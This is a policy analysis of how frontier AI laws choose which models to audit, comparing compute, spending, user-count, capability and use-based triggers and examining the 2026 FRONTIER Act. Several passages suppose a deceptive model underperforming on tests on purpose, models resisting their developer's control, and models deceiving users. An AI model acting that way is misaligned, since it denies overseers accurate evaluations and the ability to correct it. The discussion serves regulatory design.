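Adding another filter would require far fewer audits than auditing every model. Suppose compute is the weak filter in the example, and a quick automated test selects 40 more models, including three of the six dangerous ones that compute missed. Auditing those 40 would catch an average of 2.7 of the three, or about one for every 15 audits. This works only if the added filter can find dangerous models that compute misses.

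### Other triggers

California's working group considered several alternatives to compute and advised against using compute alone. The main measures differ in when their values become known, how companies can avoid them and which dangers they miss.

| Trigger | When it is known | How a company could avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Distil a larger model, or use more compute when the model answers | Capable models that took little compute to train |
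| Company spending or revenue | From budgets and yearly accounts | Classify AI work as something else | Small, efficient developers, and with a revenue test, those that sell nothing yet |
| Number of users | Mostly after release | Publish the weights, so that nobody has to register | Models that only staff use, and misuse by a few people |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Choose easy tests, or train the model to do badly on them | Abilities that nobody tests for |
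| Area of use | When someone decides how to use the model | Describe the use differently | Dangers that arise in training or in every use |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

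Training compute will probably become harder to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count a training run that fails and restarts, or the computation a model uses to keep learning after release. They would also have to decide how to treat a small model whose design was generated by a much larger one. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be over the threshold in one state and under it in another.

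Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method, or a disloyal employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even though each took little compute to train. They think AI developers are more like banks than like drugs. American law regulates banks largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, but it regulates drugs one by one, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

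The comparison is persuasive for security and for the use of models inside companies. But spending is a poor guide to danger when an efficient developer can match a rich one, as DeepSeek has shown. The sample law also counts only research aimed at models whose abilities are comparable to human cognition or better, so a company could argue that its research doesn't count because its aims were more modest.

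Auditors also can't use a spending trigger to decide which of a company's models to examine first. Compute could help, since it predicts capability best among models that one developer trained by similar methods. A regulator could use spending to choose the companies and compute to rank each company's models.

**Number of users.** The European Commission can already consider user numbers when it designates a model as a systemic risk. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. Heim and Koessler think the number of users tracks the risk of accidents well and the risk of misuse to some extent. It may not track risk at all for a model that resists its developer's control, or one that criminals steal before release.

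A trigger based on how widely a model is used suits harms such as bad advice to suicidal users, which grow with the number of conversations. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute so that regulators catch both the most capable models and the most widely used ones. A usage trigger works less well for open-weight models, because people can run them without registering with anyone.

If a law used measured capability as its trigger, a developer could avoid it by choosing tests that its model does badly on, and a deceptive model might underperform on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold avoids this last problem because the duty to test applies before anyone knows the result.

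Effective compute, a compromise between compute and capability, multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of its training methods. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as older ones, would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, because the size of the adjustment depends on the choice of performance test and checking it could require access to a company's trade secrets.

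Until March 2025, Texas legislators were considering HB 1709, a bill that would have regulated AI systems by area of use, covering those that affect access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was too broad. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

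New York City's law on hiring tools has the opposite fault, since its narrow definition lets an employer conclude that its own tool isn't covered. Better drafting could reduce both problems, but it wouldn't help with a model that deceives its users, because the deception is hard for users to notice and comes from training.

### Combining triggers badly

Adding a trigger helps only if a model can qualify under either one. A law that requires both misses every model that either trigger alone would miss.

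The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would apparently not cover a new system in its first year on sale. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at American cloud prices. An operator that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a new system has no earlier revenue.

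Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill wouldn't have covered that breach. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The main OpenAI model involved was an unreleased prototype in a test.

A threshold set in dollars also corresponds to more FLOP as computing gets cheaper. At $2 an hour for an H100 processor running at half its peak speed, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $112 million, just above the bill's $100 million threshold. If the price halved, a developer could use almost 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching that threshold.

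### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal plan for combining a compute threshold with audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. How much scrutiny a company gets depends on its revenue and spending over the previous three years.

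| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties, on top of those in the tier above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use |
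| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The compliance audit is a process audit of the company's own framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't pass with one that left out a required subject.

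The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's plan and practices are good enough. Its work includes models that only the company's staff use, which many laws don't cover. It sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't hold back a bad one. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check the verifier's findings.

The bill defines "good enough" as reducing risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to calculate because estimates of rare failures are often wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model should have failed.

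Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and expects competition to improve verifiers. He argues that no developer would want one known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But Scholl worries that developers, who choose their own verifiers, will want quick, cheap ones. The main deterrent to leniency is that a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects verifiers from claims over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

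The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90, and renewing a final order requires a new finding of danger. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

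Under the bill, if a verifier recommends repairs, the company must say within 14 days what it will do, and the verifier then says whether that is adequate. The bill penalises a company that fails to answer but doesn't clearly require it to make the repairs. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, rather than waiting until a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026).

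#### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them, but this power does not extend to lowering them. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to aim for thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account more efficient algorithms, which are the main reason a threshold might need to fall.

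If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth of that by a review two years later. The Under Secretary could leave the threshold at 10^26, about nine times the new requirement, or raise it further. Lowering it would take a new law, which isn't needed to lower the EU's threshold.

Raising the compute threshold would shorten the auditors' list without making compute any better at finding dangerous models. A threshold that can only rise would still let companies plan a training run without worrying that officials will later lower the threshold to cover it, and raising it may be necessary if hundreds of models exceed 10^26 by 2030, as Epoch AI forecasts.

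The tiers for large companies still leave out dangerous models trained below the compute threshold. A very large developer remains covered after training one model above the threshold, but its framework has to cover only models above 10^26 operations, and emergency orders apply only to those models and modified versions of them. If the company then trained a separate, more dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, neither would apply to it. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the law could cover everything the company does.

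Requiring developers to meet both the revenue and the spending test leaves another gap. King gives the example of a research company that spends well over $10 billion before it earns any revenue. It wouldn't count as a very large developer, or even a large one, since that takes $50 million in revenue. It would need neither a compliance audit nor a verifier. If only its staff used its models, it wouldn't have to publish model reports either, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders.

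King would let a company qualify as very large through revenue or spending. This seems sensible, because the company would still need to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the change would add few companies that the rule isn't meant to cover. He would also allow the compute threshold to fall, and let a model qualify by scoring high on any one of several tests chosen by the Department of Commerce. The government could run these tests itself on publicly available models. For unreleased models, it would depend on the developer, which might prefer not to know the score.

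#### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was referred that day to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

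The main dispute has been about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If it displaced SB 315, some developers that Illinois will require to have audits could avoid them, because SB 315, unlike the bill, has no spending test.

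On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which stricter state laws would still apply. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the sponsors had not released the new text by 29 November, so it is unclear whether they have also changed the thresholds.

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on AI testing and audits, which would also let states set stricter rules.
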